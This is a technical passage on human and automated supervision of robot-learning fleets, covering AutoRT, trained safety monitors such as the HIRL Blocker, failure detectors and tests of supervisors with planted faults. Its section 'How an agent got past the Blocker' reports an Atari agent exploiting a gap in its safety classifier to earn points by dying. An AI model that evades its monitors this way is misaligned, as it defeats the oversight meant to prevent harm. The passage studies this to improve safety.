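*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind ran a fleet of robots in four office buildings for seven months. Each robot, an arm on a wheeled base, drove around looking for objects. A language model then proposed tasks and chose whether a person, a script or a learned policy should carry them out. The system collected data for later training and did not update a policy while it ran.

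The project used 53 robots in total, more than 20 of them at once at its busiest, and recorded about 77,000 attempts. One person supervised three to five mobile robots, or up to eight stationary ones, which were easier to watch because they moved over a smaller area.

The safety rules did not rely on the supervisor alone:

- Every robot paused if the force on its joints exceeded a threshold.
- Every robot had a physical emergency stop.
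- At least one person had to have all the robots in their line of sight, unless a barrier closed off the workspace.
- Staff removed objects that were unsafe for a robot to handle.

The sight-line rule limits how far one person's robots can spread out, but it doesn't ensure that the person is looking at the right one. Supervisors also had to teleoperate the robots. With three robots per person, the software assigned teleoperation to less than a third of the attempts so that each supervisor would have enough time to do it.

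Ahn and colleagues gave teleoperation priority, even if it meant that robots working alone got help less often. People steered the robot in only 4 per cent of attempts, and 82 per cent of those succeeded. A script that picked up objects made 95 per cent of attempts and succeeded in 21 per cent of them, while the learned policy made about 1 per cent and succeeded in under 5 per cent of them. The ratio of three to five robots per person therefore comes mostly from simple scripted picking, where a person can usually leave a failed grasp alone. It is weak evidence of how many robots one person could watch when a policy explores near fragile parts.

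People also had to reject unsuitable tasks. In a sample of 259 proposed tasks, 31 were unsafe or impossible. The language model's own check caught only 17 of these, and the other 14 went to teleoperators, who refused them. This kind of check suits a supervisor shared among several robots, because the robot can wait for the answer.

### Fleets in 2026

Newer fleets reduce the supervisor's load by learning from the robots' own attempts. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots at AgiBot. The eight tasks included restocking groceries and making tea, which can take three to five minutes. People could intervene, but the policy also learned by reinforcement from its unaided successes and failures. After practice that typically lasted a few hours, it succeeded in 95 per cent of attempts on average.

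*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) uses up to 96 robots. People first train the policy with demonstrations and HG-DAgger corrections. After that, they only reset the scene and mark each attempt as a success or failure. When an attempt fails, the software takes a clip of up to three seconds from just before the end and searches the whole fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. It then trains the policy more often on what the robots did in those moments, and never trains it to imitate the failed attempt.

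On a phone-packaging task, success rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent. Across five tasks, the final policies succeeded in 93.3 to 99.2 per cent of 120 trials, run on two robots that had collected no training data.

A correction is useful only while the robot is in trouble, but a supervisor can mark an attempt or reset a scene a minute late and lose nothing but practice time.

The remaining work still adds up in a large fleet. If each attempt lasts 60 s and each manual reset takes 10 s, the fan-out is 7. A fleet of 96 robots then needs at least 14 people, and more to keep robots from waiting for resets.

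Faults also become routine at this scale. In the 96-robot run, one occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, and faults took up 1.3 per cent of total robot time, or about 27 minutes per fault. The other robots kept practising, because the software did not make them wait for one another.

### Sending a failure to the right person

A remote supervisor can serve robots in several buildings but can't pick up a dropped part. Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, tested a way to divide failures between a remote and an on-site person. Their method, ARFA, scores each person as

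Λ(R − C).

Λ estimates how well the person's abilities match the physical effort, thought and speed that the failure demands. R is higher for people who have resolved past failures quickly, especially if the new failure is urgent. C is the person's share of total repair time so far. The failure goes to whoever has the higher score.

Suppose both people can fix an urgent failure, so Λ is 1 for each. The on-site person is faster, with an R of 0.85 compared with the remote person's 0.70, but has done 70 per cent of the repair work. The on-site person scores 0.15 and the remote person scores 0.40, so the remote person gets the call.

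Twenty people took part in pairs. One person in each pair was on site and wore an augmented-reality headset, while the other worked remotely using a screen. Both solved Sudoku puzzles while a robot collected medicines from shelves. The robot interrupted one of them whenever it met a planned failure, such as a hidden label or a box too large to grip.

| Measure | Random assignment | ARFA |
|---|---|---|
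| Robot idle time from failures | 313 s | 258 s |
| Time to finish the whole task | 633 s | 572 s |
| Failures resolved within the time limit | 69% | 85% |
| Difference in repair time between the two people | 132 s | 34 s |
| Sudokus solved per minute | 1.38 | 1.37 |

Robot idle time fell by 18 per cent, and the repair work was more evenly shared. Genua and colleagues measured workload only as time spent on repairs, so the results don't show whether people found the work less tiring. Random assignment is also easy to beat. A fixed rule that sent every physical job to the on-site person and most other jobs to the remote one might have achieved much of the gain.

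The study used one robot, so no failure had to wait while someone dealt with another robot. In a fleet, the on-site person could become the bottleneck, because only that person can do the physical resets.

### Adding a second peg bench

With manual resets, the peg bench has a fan-out of only 1.5, because each five-second attempt needs ten seconds of handling. A second bench would run unwatched while the supervisor reset the first, so the group should keep one bench per person.

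When a script resets the bench, the supervisor is needed only if the reset fails. If an attempt and its reset take 10 s together, and one reset in 20 fails and takes a minute to fix, each bench needs the supervisor about every 200 s. The formula then gives four benches per supervisor. In the queueing model, the average wait for the supervisor is 14 s with two benches and 32 s with three.

These figures apply only once the policy no longer needs corrections at the rim, because a supervisor who is still correcting it has to watch every attempt. Two benches would be a sensible start. Each bench needs its own way to keep the robot still while someone reaches in, and a single stop button should halt both, so that a supervisor in a hurry can't press the wrong button.

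## Replacing the human's watch with a trained monitor

A monitor is a trained model that flags or blocks the robot's bad actions, even when the supervisor isn't watching. Some monitors also steer the robot to safety, whereas the triggers described earlier only call a person.

### A classifier trained on a person's blocks

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders and colleagues tested such a monitor on agents (learning programs) that played three Atari games. Their scheme, HIRL (human intervention reinforcement learning), works as follows:

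1. A person watches a new agent play a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours. If the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person blocks it, the game receives a safe action instead, and the agent gets a penalty.
2. The researchers pause the game and train a classifier, the Blocker, to predict from the screen and the proposed action whether the person would have blocked it.
3. The person leaves. The game runs at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours, and the Blocker decides what to block.

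Nothing in an Atari game is harmful, so the researchers designated certain events as catastrophes, all of them avoidable at the last moment. In Pong, the catastrophe is moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it is the agent shooting its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it is losing a life on the first level.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With HIRL there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000. On the peg bench, one accident in 10,000 commands would mean about one accident in every run of 200 attempts.

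William Saunders and Girish Sastry, who co-wrote the paper, were the human supervisors. They knew exactly which events counted as catastrophes and why accurate labels mattered, so the results are weak evidence of how a Blocker would perform if trained on a hired supervisor's decisions.

### Choosing the threshold

The Blocker gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1 and blocks it if the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer dangerous actions but blocks more safe ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed commands on the peg bench are dangerous. A threshold of 0.1 might block all 10 along with 200 safe ones, while a threshold of 0.5 might block only 20 safe ones but let one dangerous command through.

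If the Blocker misses a dangerous movement, something can break, whereas a false alarm means the robot gets less practice. But if the Blocker stops most of the downward movements near the hole, the robot can't learn to insert the peg. Saunders and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn the task. This gives the most cautious setting that still allows learning, though it may not catch every danger.

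In Pong, the Blocker also worked on agents that had contributed nothing to its training data. One of them had earned rewards for entering the forbidden strip, and the Blocker still stopped it every time. However, this danger is among the easiest to recognise because it depends only on the height of the paddle.

### Why a penalty alone did not work

The Blocker could eventually be removed if penalties taught the agent to avoid danger permanently. To test this, the researchers trained other agents that received penalties for catastrophes but were no longer blocked after the human phase. The catastrophe rate did not appear to be heading towards zero in any of the three games, even though the penalty in Pong and Road Runner was larger than the total reward an agent could earn in an episode.

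In Pong, the cause was catastrophic forgetting. A neural network uses the same adjustable numbers for everything it has learned. Once the agent avoids the forbidden strip, its new data contain almost no examples of it, and updates that improve other parts of its play can overwrite the avoidance. The agent then enters the strip again, receives the penalty and relearns to avoid it.

The researchers confirmed this by counting how often a trained HIRL agent still attempted a catastrophe, with the Blocker there to stop it:

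| How the agent chose actions | Attempts per episode, learning on | Attempts per episode, learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to its probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Switching off learning helped, but removing the randomness while the agent was still learning did not. During training, the probability of a catastrophic action ranged from one in a billion to three in ten. A robot that has avoided the camera stand for 1,000 attempts may therefore swing towards it after the next update, so the protection must stay in place while the policy is learning.

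### How an agent got past the Blocker

In Road Runner, an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the easy first level. An early version of the Blocker stopped the agent from doing this in the usual way, but after 16 million frames the death rate had risen almost to that of an agent without oversight. Videos showed the agent running along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote to catch it. This position looked different from the usual ones, and the Blocker presumably failed to recognise it as dangerous.

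Random exploration found a gap in the Blocker's coverage, and dying there earned points, so training made the behaviour more common. The agent could learn this without detecting the Blocker. On the peg bench, a Blocker trained mostly with the board in the centre might allow a hard push when the board is near the edge of the box. If such pushes sometimes seat the peg, the policy will learn to make more of them.

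The researchers then checked the 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting mislabeled ones, and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Expert overseers' mistakes had therefore caused many of the deaths, and a tired supervisor would probably make more mistakes.

### How much human time the labels take

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person has to spend watching as

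C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 s, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

A human has to watch a safer agent for longer to collect the same number of examples. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the strip, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching, or eight hours a day, every day, for almost a year. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every ledge it could fall from. The researchers estimate that watching them all would take at least a year, and at 0.8 s per frame it would take about two and a half years.

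The same problem would arise on the peg bench. If the arm swings towards the camera stand once in 500 attempts, collecting 120 examples would take 60,000 attempts. At 15 seconds each, including the reset, they would take 250 hours.

Creating the dangerous situations deliberately is much faster than waiting for them to occur. In Space Invaders, the agent responded to the first penalties by staying at the left of the screen, away from the other barriers. The researchers estimated that labelling would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes in the centre or on the right. The peg-bench group could train its Blocker on staged swings towards a foam block, like those suggested for testing supervisors.

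### UniIntervene: recovering from stalled progress

More recent systems for real robots mostly take over a different part of the supervisor's job, which is to notice that the robot is stuck and get it moving again. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, use a network that predicts what the next camera image will look like and estimates its value V, from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at completion. A second network estimates the risk that progress has stalled:

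R = (1 − V) Σ 0.9ⁱ(0.005 − ΔVᵢ).

ΔVᵢ is the change in value i steps ago, and the sum covers the last eight steps. The system takes over when its estimate of R reaches 0, which means recent progress has dropped to 0.005 per step or less. At 0.005 per step, the whole task would take 200 steps. If a peg sits on the rim with V constant at 0.4, R is about 0.017 and the system intervenes. If V rises by 0.02 per step, R is about −0.05 and the policy continues.

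To recover, the system searches a memory of 120 to 240 situations from earlier attempts for the one most like the current situation. Each is stored with a better situation that followed it, and a recovery policy steers the robot towards the one stored with the closest match. On two tasks, removing the memory left the trigger's accuracy unchanged but reduced the success rate from 95 to 85 per cent.

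The paper reports 57 per cent fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL across five tasks on a real arm. That figure is the drop in the share of training steps under human control, from 34.3 to 14.6 per cent, and doesn't show how often people intervened. Average success rose from 81 to 88 per cent, but this was only seven more successes in 100 test attempts, so it could be chance.

The experiments tested the monitor on stalled progress, not harm. As with a stall alert, nothing triggers the monitor if the robot does damage while making progress. Deng and colleagues leave rare, unsafe and unfamiliar failures to a person, so someone still has to watch. Their system saves steering time but probably much less watching time.

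### AutoSERL: rules from one demonstration

AutoSERL, which Liu and colleagues introduced in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, removes the person who corrects the robot. Its monitor is a set of geometric rules based on a single demonstration, with no trained network:

- **Drifting away.** The software compares the gripper with a section of the demonstrated path that moves forward over time. If the gripper is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in that section, the software guides it back to within 5 mm, unless that would mean going backwards.
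- **Getting stuck.** If the nearest point on the path has moved less than 5 mm in 20 steps while the robot is near the target object, the robot returns to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.
- **Ending the help.** Once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions, the software switches off all further help.

Policies trained with this help succeeded without it in 50 of 50 tests on each of six tasks, including inserting a plug and opening a drawer. On five of the tasks, AutoSERL needed no more training time than HIL-SERL with human corrections. For example, the robot learned to hang up a spoon in 35 minutes with AutoSERL and 70 with HIL-SERL. But the robot always started from the same arrangement in these comparisons, and a person still marked the outcomes.

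The components depend on one another. Guiding the robot back to the path without the rule for handling a stuck robot did worse than no help, because it could lead the robot into positions where it jammed. When the help never ended, performance on the drawer task peaked and then declined. Corrections should therefore stop once the robot can manage alone, but a guard against harm has to stay on because the robot can forget what it has learned.

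Liu and colleagues argue that the rules also prevent collisions, because the demonstration keeps a safe distance from obstacles, but they did not measure collisions or damage. The rules use only the gripper's pose, so they would not detect a person's hand in the demonstrated path and might steer the gripper towards it.

### The same systems on other tasks

*UniIntervene++*, from the group behind UniIntervene, compares both systems with HIL-SERL and a new system of its own on five real tasks:

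| System | Average success | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

AutoSERL needed human control for 0.1 per cent of steps when inserting a tube and 34 per cent when folding a towel. In one attempt to move a ring, the gripper closed but missed the ring. AutoSERL returned the gripper to the demonstrated path without reopening it, and the robot continued without the ring.

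The new system learns which of three options works best in each situation: following the learned policy, steering the robot back to a demonstrated path, or running a program that performs the task using estimated object positions. Automatic help controlled more than half of the training steps, so the robot did not learn alone, even though people controlled only a small share. Without the task program, success fell to zero on both tasks in a follow-up test, so a group using the system would need such a program for each new task. A person also remained ready to override the robot, mainly in early training, when the policy could reach unsafe states.

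### Failure detectors for large pretrained policies

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes VLA-TuG, a small network that uses a vision-language-action model's internal activity to score the risk of failure. The researchers trained it on the moments before a mistake, because images from afterwards already show a failed attempt. An alarm counts as early only if it comes no later than the mistake. The researchers used Gemini, another AI model, to label when mistakes happened in the videos.

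VLA-TuG was tested on a real robot at thresholds that produced false alarms in 0 to 40 per cent of successful attempts. Averaged over that range, it detected 48 per cent of failures in time on familiar tasks and 26 per cent on tasks left out of its training. Random alarms would catch at most 20 per cent, so the detector was only slightly better than chance on new tasks.

A group can also set a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of early detections. The software then looks for a threshold that meets both limits with 90 per cent confidence. In simulation, it found none in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the target. When it did find a threshold, that threshold always met both limits on familiar tasks. On new tasks, it met the false-alarm limit in only 40 to 86 per cent of runs.

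Even a fairly accurate detector gives mostly false alarms once failures are rare. The share of alarms that are real is

πβ / [πβ + (1 − π)α],

where π is the share of attempts that fail, β is the share of failures detected and α is the false-alarm rate. With β at 80 per cent and α at 20 per cent, four in five alarms are real if half of all attempts fail. If only one attempt in 50 fails, fewer than one alarm in 13 is real. A threshold that works early in training may therefore cause constant interruptions later.

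The detector in *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) needs no recorded failures. It raises an alarm if the policy's internal activity is unlike anything in its training data, or if successive plans keep conflicting. In tests with two policies on six real tasks, it scored from 0.63 to 1.00 on a measure that combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are real, where 1 is perfect. It can miss a robot that steadily does the wrong thing, such as stopping early or ignoring an instruction. Seligmann and colleagues warn against relying on it alone for safety, especially around people.

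A detector that needs no examples of failure can get its threshold from very few runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets the threshold at the highest score reached in 19 successful attempts. A twentieth successful attempt of the same kind would have a one in 20 chance of scoring higher than all of them, so the expected false-alarm rate is 5 per cent. But with only 19 attempts, there is a 14 per cent chance (0.9¹⁹) that the true rate exceeds 10 per cent. The method also doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses.

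Detection rates from different papers are hard to compare. The surgical study counts a failure as detected if the score is above the threshold when the failure starts or afterward. Podolinsky and colleagues would often count such a detection as too late.

### What monitors and people each miss

A monitor doesn't get tired or bored, and it can respond faster than a person. VLA-TuG takes about a tenth of a millisecond per check, but it checks only when the policy makes a new plan, which was every 0.4 s in one set of simulated tests. At 0.2 m/s, the arm moves 8 cm between checks, enough to cross the full height of the peg bench's box, so a monitor that checks this infrequently cannot replace a force limit.

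People are better than trained monitors at recognising dangers that nobody thought to include in the training data. A supervisor who has never seen a coffee cup on the bench will still stop the arm from knocking it over. The Blocker's training data has no label for that event, and a novelty detector may not distinguish it from a harmless change.

A policy that is still learning also changes the situations a monitor has to judge, and it may be rewarded for reaching ones the monitor misjudges. VLA-TuG and VLA-FAIL monitored policies that had finished training, so their results may be too optimistic for a robot that is still exploring.

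Using both a monitor and a person makes sense if they catch different problems. The monitor could handle stalls and known hazards while the person looks for anything unusual. But people may watch less carefully once a monitor is running, and none of these studies measured whether they do.

### Handing over in stages

A group can transfer the work gradually, provided that the hardware limits prevent injury even if the monitor fails completely:

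1. **The monitor runs silently.** The supervisor works as before while the software records when the monitor would have acted. Someone reviews the video of every disagreement, since either the person or the monitor may have been wrong, and corrects the labels before retraining.
2. **The monitor can stop the arm.** The supervisor still watches and can override it. The threshold starts low and rises only until the robot can learn.
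3. **The supervisor stops watching for short periods.** They might ignore the robot for 10 attempts, then review the recording and inspect the bench. If nothing went wrong, the next period could be 20 attempts. Any missed danger means returning to the previous stage.
4. **The supervisor is on call.** They watch again after any change to the objects, gripper, cameras or layout, and for a short period each day in case the policy has changed in a way the monitor does not handle.

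The third stage adapts a method from *UniIntervene++*, which regularly runs the policy without help for a set number of steps. The software lengthens these periods after several good results in a row and shortens them if the robot strays too far or a safety problem occurs. Here the periods would test the monitor instead of the policy.

On the peg bench, the monitor could take over watching for stalls first, because a stuck peg is easy to detect and a miss wastes at most the rest of a five-second attempt. It should take over watching for swings towards the camera stand only after it has stopped many staged swings, with the board in different positions and the policy at different stages of training.

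## Testing a supervised training loop before relying on it

A supervisor who guards a training loop acts as a sensor for dangerous movements, so a group can test that person much as it would test a force sensor, by producing known dangers and counting how many the person stops. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Consideration for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, say a developer should show that the person supervising a self-driving test car is alert enough to respond in time and handles failures adequately, and that the car fails in ways a person can supervise. The time budget helps with the last requirement by showing which dangers leave enough time for a stop, but the group still has to measure whether the supervisor actually stops them.

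### Hits, false alarms and response time

The hit rate is the share of dangerous events that the supervisor stops before a deadline, such as the moment the gripper would touch the camera stand. A late stop counts as a miss. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless attempts that the supervisor stops. The response time runs from the start of the dangerous movement until the supervisor presses stop.

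Anyone can reach a high hit rate by stopping the arm at every twitch. Hofer and Schwaninger, who studied airport screeners looking for threats in X-ray images, therefore advise against using the hit rate alone. One of the measures they recommend is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose one supervisor stops 95 per cent of dangers and 20 per cent of harmless attempts, which gives a d′ of 2.5. A colleague who stops 90 per cent of dangers and 2 per cent of harmless attempts has a d′ of 3.3. The colleague is better at telling danger from ordinary movement but still misses twice as many dangers. The group should ask the colleague to stop the arm at slighter signs and accept more false alarms.

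The slowest response time matters more than the average, and it is the one to use in the stopping-distance formula. If 59 responses are a fair sample, the group can be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of future responses will be faster than the slowest of the 59.

### Which faults to plant

Airports already test baggage screeners this way. They typically project images of fictional threats onto X-rays of real bags and record whether the screener reacts, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One Year Later*, trace the principle to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspection.

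To test the supervisor on the peg bench, a script can briefly take over from the policy and produce a fault. The test needs different faults for each of the supervisor's jobs, because someone who spots every crooked peg may still miss a problem with the arm's elbow.

| Planted fault | Job it tests | Correct response | What keeps it harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper drifts at 3 cm/s towards a foam copy of the camera stand | Guarding against harm | Stop before contact | Foam, low speed, and a script that halts by itself |
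| Peg rests on the rim and makes no progress | Correcting the task | Take over after about a second | Force well below the limit |
| Attempt ends with the peg 2 mm short of its seat | Judging success | Press the failure key | No unusual movement |
| Scripted reset leaves the peg tilted | Resetting the scene | Refuse to start | The arm waits for a keypress |

The normal speed and force limits stay on during the test, and the group first runs each fault 20 times with nobody near the arm. The script never moves the arm towards a person and never runs while someone is resetting the board. The test therefore can't measure how well a supervisor protects people, so hardware still has to provide that protection. The group keeps attempts with planted faults out of the training data.

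If some planted faults look artificial, the test can understate how often the supervisor misses real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had screeners rate a sample of projected images in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, and 34 per cent showed a visible artefact, an unrealistic scenario or both. Suppose a third of the faults planted on the bench are recognisably artificial, and the supervisor catches all of those but misses 15 per cent of the rest. The test would show a miss rate of 10 per cent instead of 15. A fault could look artificial because the robot freezes briefly as the script takes over, or because it moves much more smoothly than it does under the policy.

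*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of representative threats. The bench needs variety too, so the script should vary the direction, the speed, the board's position and the moment in the attempt.

### When and how often to plant them

Supervisors should know that the software will plant faults, but not when. If it plants them at random, with a 1 in 50 chance on each attempt, supervisors can't predict the next one. After each stop, the screen shows whether the danger was planted. Until then, the supervisor treats it as real, because someone who assumes that a swing is only a test may let the arm hit the camera stand.

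At 400 attempts a day, planting a fault in one of every 50 attempts gives eight planted faults a day. If the policy causes a danger in one attempt in 200, planting makes dangers five times as common. People miss fewer dangers when dangers are common, so the measured miss rate applies only while the planting continues. The group can keep planting at the same rate for as long as it trains, as airports do, or test at the natural rate of one in 200 and wait four times as long for the same number of faults.

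The faults should also occur throughout the shift. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter on aviation-security research, describes a study in which screeners' hit rate fell by 2 per cent after ten minutes of heavy work, then fell faster later in the shift. The European Union lets screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time.

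A test from nine to ten in the morning gives little information about how the loop will perform at four in the afternoon. If two of the eight daily faults come in the last quarter of the shift, collecting 60 faults from that period takes 30 working days, so shortening the shift is quicker.

### How many faults are enough

If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching n planted faults in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, which is roughly 3/n. Catching all 60 planted faults therefore gives a bound of about 5 per cent, and a bound of 1 per cent takes about 300. Every miss raises the bound:

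| Misses | Upper bound after 60 faults | Upper bound after 300 faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 10.1% | 2.1% |

The group has to decide in advance how many faults the test will include. A supervisor who misses 5 per cent of faults has about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score on 60 faults, but a 21 per cent chance of at least one perfect score over five tries. A good supervisor who misses only 2 per cent will still miss at least one of 60 faults about 70 per cent of the time, so a single miss is a reason to collect more data before judging the person.

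The bound also assumes that the faults are independent trials. A supervisor who spends ten minutes on the phone may miss every fault in that time, so 60 faults spread over eight days are better evidence than 60 in one afternoon. If the 60 faults are split among six supervisors and each catches all ten of theirs, the bound of 5 per cent applies only to the team's average. The bound for any one supervisor is 26 per cent.

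The expected number of dangers that get through each day is

attempts per day × dangers per attempt × miss rate.

With 400 attempts a day, one danger in 200 attempts and a miss rate of 5 per cent, a supervisor would miss one danger every ten days on average. The chance of missing at least one in a five-day week is about 40 per cent. A miss rate of 1 per cent would lengthen the interval to 50 days, but proving that rate with eight planted faults a day would take more than seven weeks. Moving the camera stand out of the arm's reach takes an afternoon and removes the danger.

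The result can get worse as the robot improves. Koopman and Osyk point out that supervision becomes harder as the automation matures, so a safety case has to account for both the expected failures and how well people actually handle them. Suppose dangers fall from one in 200 attempts to one in 1,000, but the miss rate rises from 5 to 30 per cent because the supervisor has so little to do. The supervisor then misses 0.12 dangers a day at the bench, slightly more than before. A test from the first week of training is therefore out of date once the policy rarely fails.

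### Why a second watcher helps less than expected

If two people each miss 5 per cent of dangers and their lapses are independent, both would miss only 0.25 per cent, and one danger would get past them every 200 days. In practice, their lapses may coincide because both look at the same error message, tire at the same hour or sit where the arm blocks the view. Each may also relax because the other is there.

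With a correlation of ρ between their misses, both miss a share

m² + ρm(1 − m)

of the dangers. At ρ = 0.2 this is 1.2 per cent, or one danger every 42 days. At ρ = 0.5 it is 2.6 per cent, or one every 19 days, which is hardly twice as good as one person alone.

To estimate how often both watchers miss the same fault, the group can give each a separate button that the other can't see or hear, and have the script halt the arm automatically at the deadline. Suppose each watcher misses 3 of 60 planted faults. If their lapses were unrelated, the chance of at least one shared miss would be about 14 per cent, and the chance of two or more about 0.5 per cent. A single shared miss could therefore be bad luck, but a second would point to a common cause. In that case, staggering the watchers' breaks and giving them different viewpoints seems more useful than adding a third person.

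A supervised training loop can involve two people but have only one watching for failures. In *ROVE*, a supervisor looks for signs of failure and pauses the humanoid robot, and an operator in a headset then matches the robot's pose and takes over. Whether the pause comes in time depends only on the supervisor's attention.

### What to log

The planted faults show how well the supervisor watches. To judge the loop as a whole, the group also needs a record of every run:

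- **Interventions per attempt, with their causes.** The supervisor picks a cause with one key after each attempt. Liu and colleagues found that people helped a learning arm when it hovered around one spot, when a wrong value estimate drove it away from the object, and when obstacles threatened a collision or a jam. The bench should add "danger" and "unnecessary, in hindsight".
- **Time under human control.** Zhao and colleagues mark each step with 1 if a person acted and 0 if the robot did. Software can calculate both the share of time and the number of takeovers from these marks.
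- **Manual resets.** The log needs the number, the duration and the reason for each.
- **Person-hours.** These include watching, resetting, labelling and waiting, for everyone present.
- **Near misses and aborts.** A near miss could be any moment when the gripper comes within 3 cm of something other than the board, or when the force limit stops the arm. Sensors should record these, because a supervisor can't report what they didn't see.

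The log should also keep the interval between each pause and the human takeover. *ROVE* cuts this interval from its training data, which is sensible for learning, but a group that deletes it altogether can no longer tell how long each takeover took.

### What four robot-learning papers report

The table compares four prominent papers: the 2025 journal article on HIL-SERL, Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025), and the 2026 papers on Q-OIL and ROVE. It covers their main text and, for Q-OIL, the appendices, so it may omit details found in the other three papers' supplements.

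| Measure | Luo and colleagues (HIL-SERL) | *π\*0.6* | Teegavarapu and colleagues (Q-OIL) | *ROVE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions per attempt | No | Only the number of attempts with interventions | Only takeovers per run, for one task | No |
| Causes of interventions | Described, not counted | Described, not counted | Stalled progress, measured in simulation | Described, not counted |
| Time under human control | Yes, as curves | No | Yes | No |
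| Manual resets | Described, not counted | Mentioned, not counted | Described, not counted | No |
| Person-hours | Only training hours per task | No | No | No |
| Near misses and aborts | No | No | No | No |

These papers are meant to show that a policy learns, and they report success rates in detail. They contain much less information about how much supervision a loop needs or how close it came to an accident. Luo and colleagues mention that a computer started up after their robot had assembled parts of its motherboard, which they take as a sign that training hadn't damaged the components. This is useful evidence about breakage, but it doesn't cover near misses.

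The choice of measure can change the conclusion. On the bag-packing task, the supervisor took over 36 times during the comparison run and 17 times during the Q-OIL run, a drop of 53 per cent, but the share of steps under human control fell by only 28 per cent. If the two runs were about equally long, the average takeover lasted about one and a half times as long in the Q-OIL run as in the comparison run.

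For box assembly, *π\*0.6* reports 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with interventions in each round of training. The split probably reflects how the company planned its data collection, so it doesn't show how often the robot needed help. Each attempt could last up to ten minutes, so a round might take as much as 160 hours of robot time. Staff hours could be far higher or lower, depending on how many robots each person watched and how long resetting and labelling took.

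### When interventions become rarer

Luo and colleagues plot the share of steps under human control, averaged over 20 attempts, and interpret its fall to zero as a sign that the policy is improving. But they also deliberately intervened less as the policy got better, so the curve partly reflects their own decisions. Their policies then succeeded in all 100 evaluation trials on nearly every task, which supports the claim that the policies improved at the task but doesn't show whether the operators would still have noticed a danger.

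The number of interventions per 100 attempts is roughly

I = p·h + u,

where p is the number of problems, h is the share the supervisor catches and u is the number of unnecessary interventions. Suppose that on Monday the robot has 20 problems per 100 attempts, and the supervisor catches 95 per cent of them and steps in twice without need. That makes 21 interventions. On Friday there are 12. The robot may now have only 10.5 problems, with the supervisor as alert as before. It may equally still have 20, of which the supervisor catches half.

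Planted faults of the same kind measure h directly. If the supervisor catches only half of the planted jams on Friday, the ten necessary interventions imply about 20 real problems, and the robot hasn't improved. Eight faults a day give only a rough value for h, so other checks are worth adding:

- Run 20 attempts with corrections switched off and all safety limits on. A better policy succeeds more often alone. Liu and colleagues tested AutoSERL's policies in this way.
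- Compare the interventions with the sensor log. If they have halved but the peg still sticks on the rim as often as before, the supervisor is letting jams pass.
- Have someone else review 30 randomly chosen attempts in which nobody intervened, and mark where they would have.
- Give the supervisor half an hour's rest. If interventions jump back up afterwards with the same policy, attention was probably the cause.

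AutoSERL uses fixed rules to decide when to intervene, so a falling intervention count must come from the robot's behaviour, not supervisor fatigue. Once the software turns off its interventions, however, the count stays at zero whatever the robot does.

### When to pause training

The group should write its pause rules before the run, because people with only 50 attempts left may be reluctant to pause. The thresholds below are suggestions for the peg bench and don't come from a standard.

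| Event | Immediate action | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| The arm touches someone, or moves while a person is within reach | Stop the arm, free the person, cut the power | The group has found the cause and changed the safeguard |
| The supervisor misses a real danger | Stop and save the recording | The group has reviewed every attempt since the last danger the supervisor caught |
| The supervisor misses a planted danger | Stop for 15 minutes | The supervisor has rested, or someone else takes over |
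| The supervisor misses two planted dangers in a set of 60 | End supervised training for the day | Shifts are shorter or automatic limits stricter, and a new test has begun |
| The force limit stops the arm three times in 50 attempts | Stop and inspect the peg, gripper and cameras | The group has repaired the fault or gone back to an earlier policy |
| Interventions halve within a day | Stop at the next reset | Unaided attempts and the sensor log show that the robot has improved |
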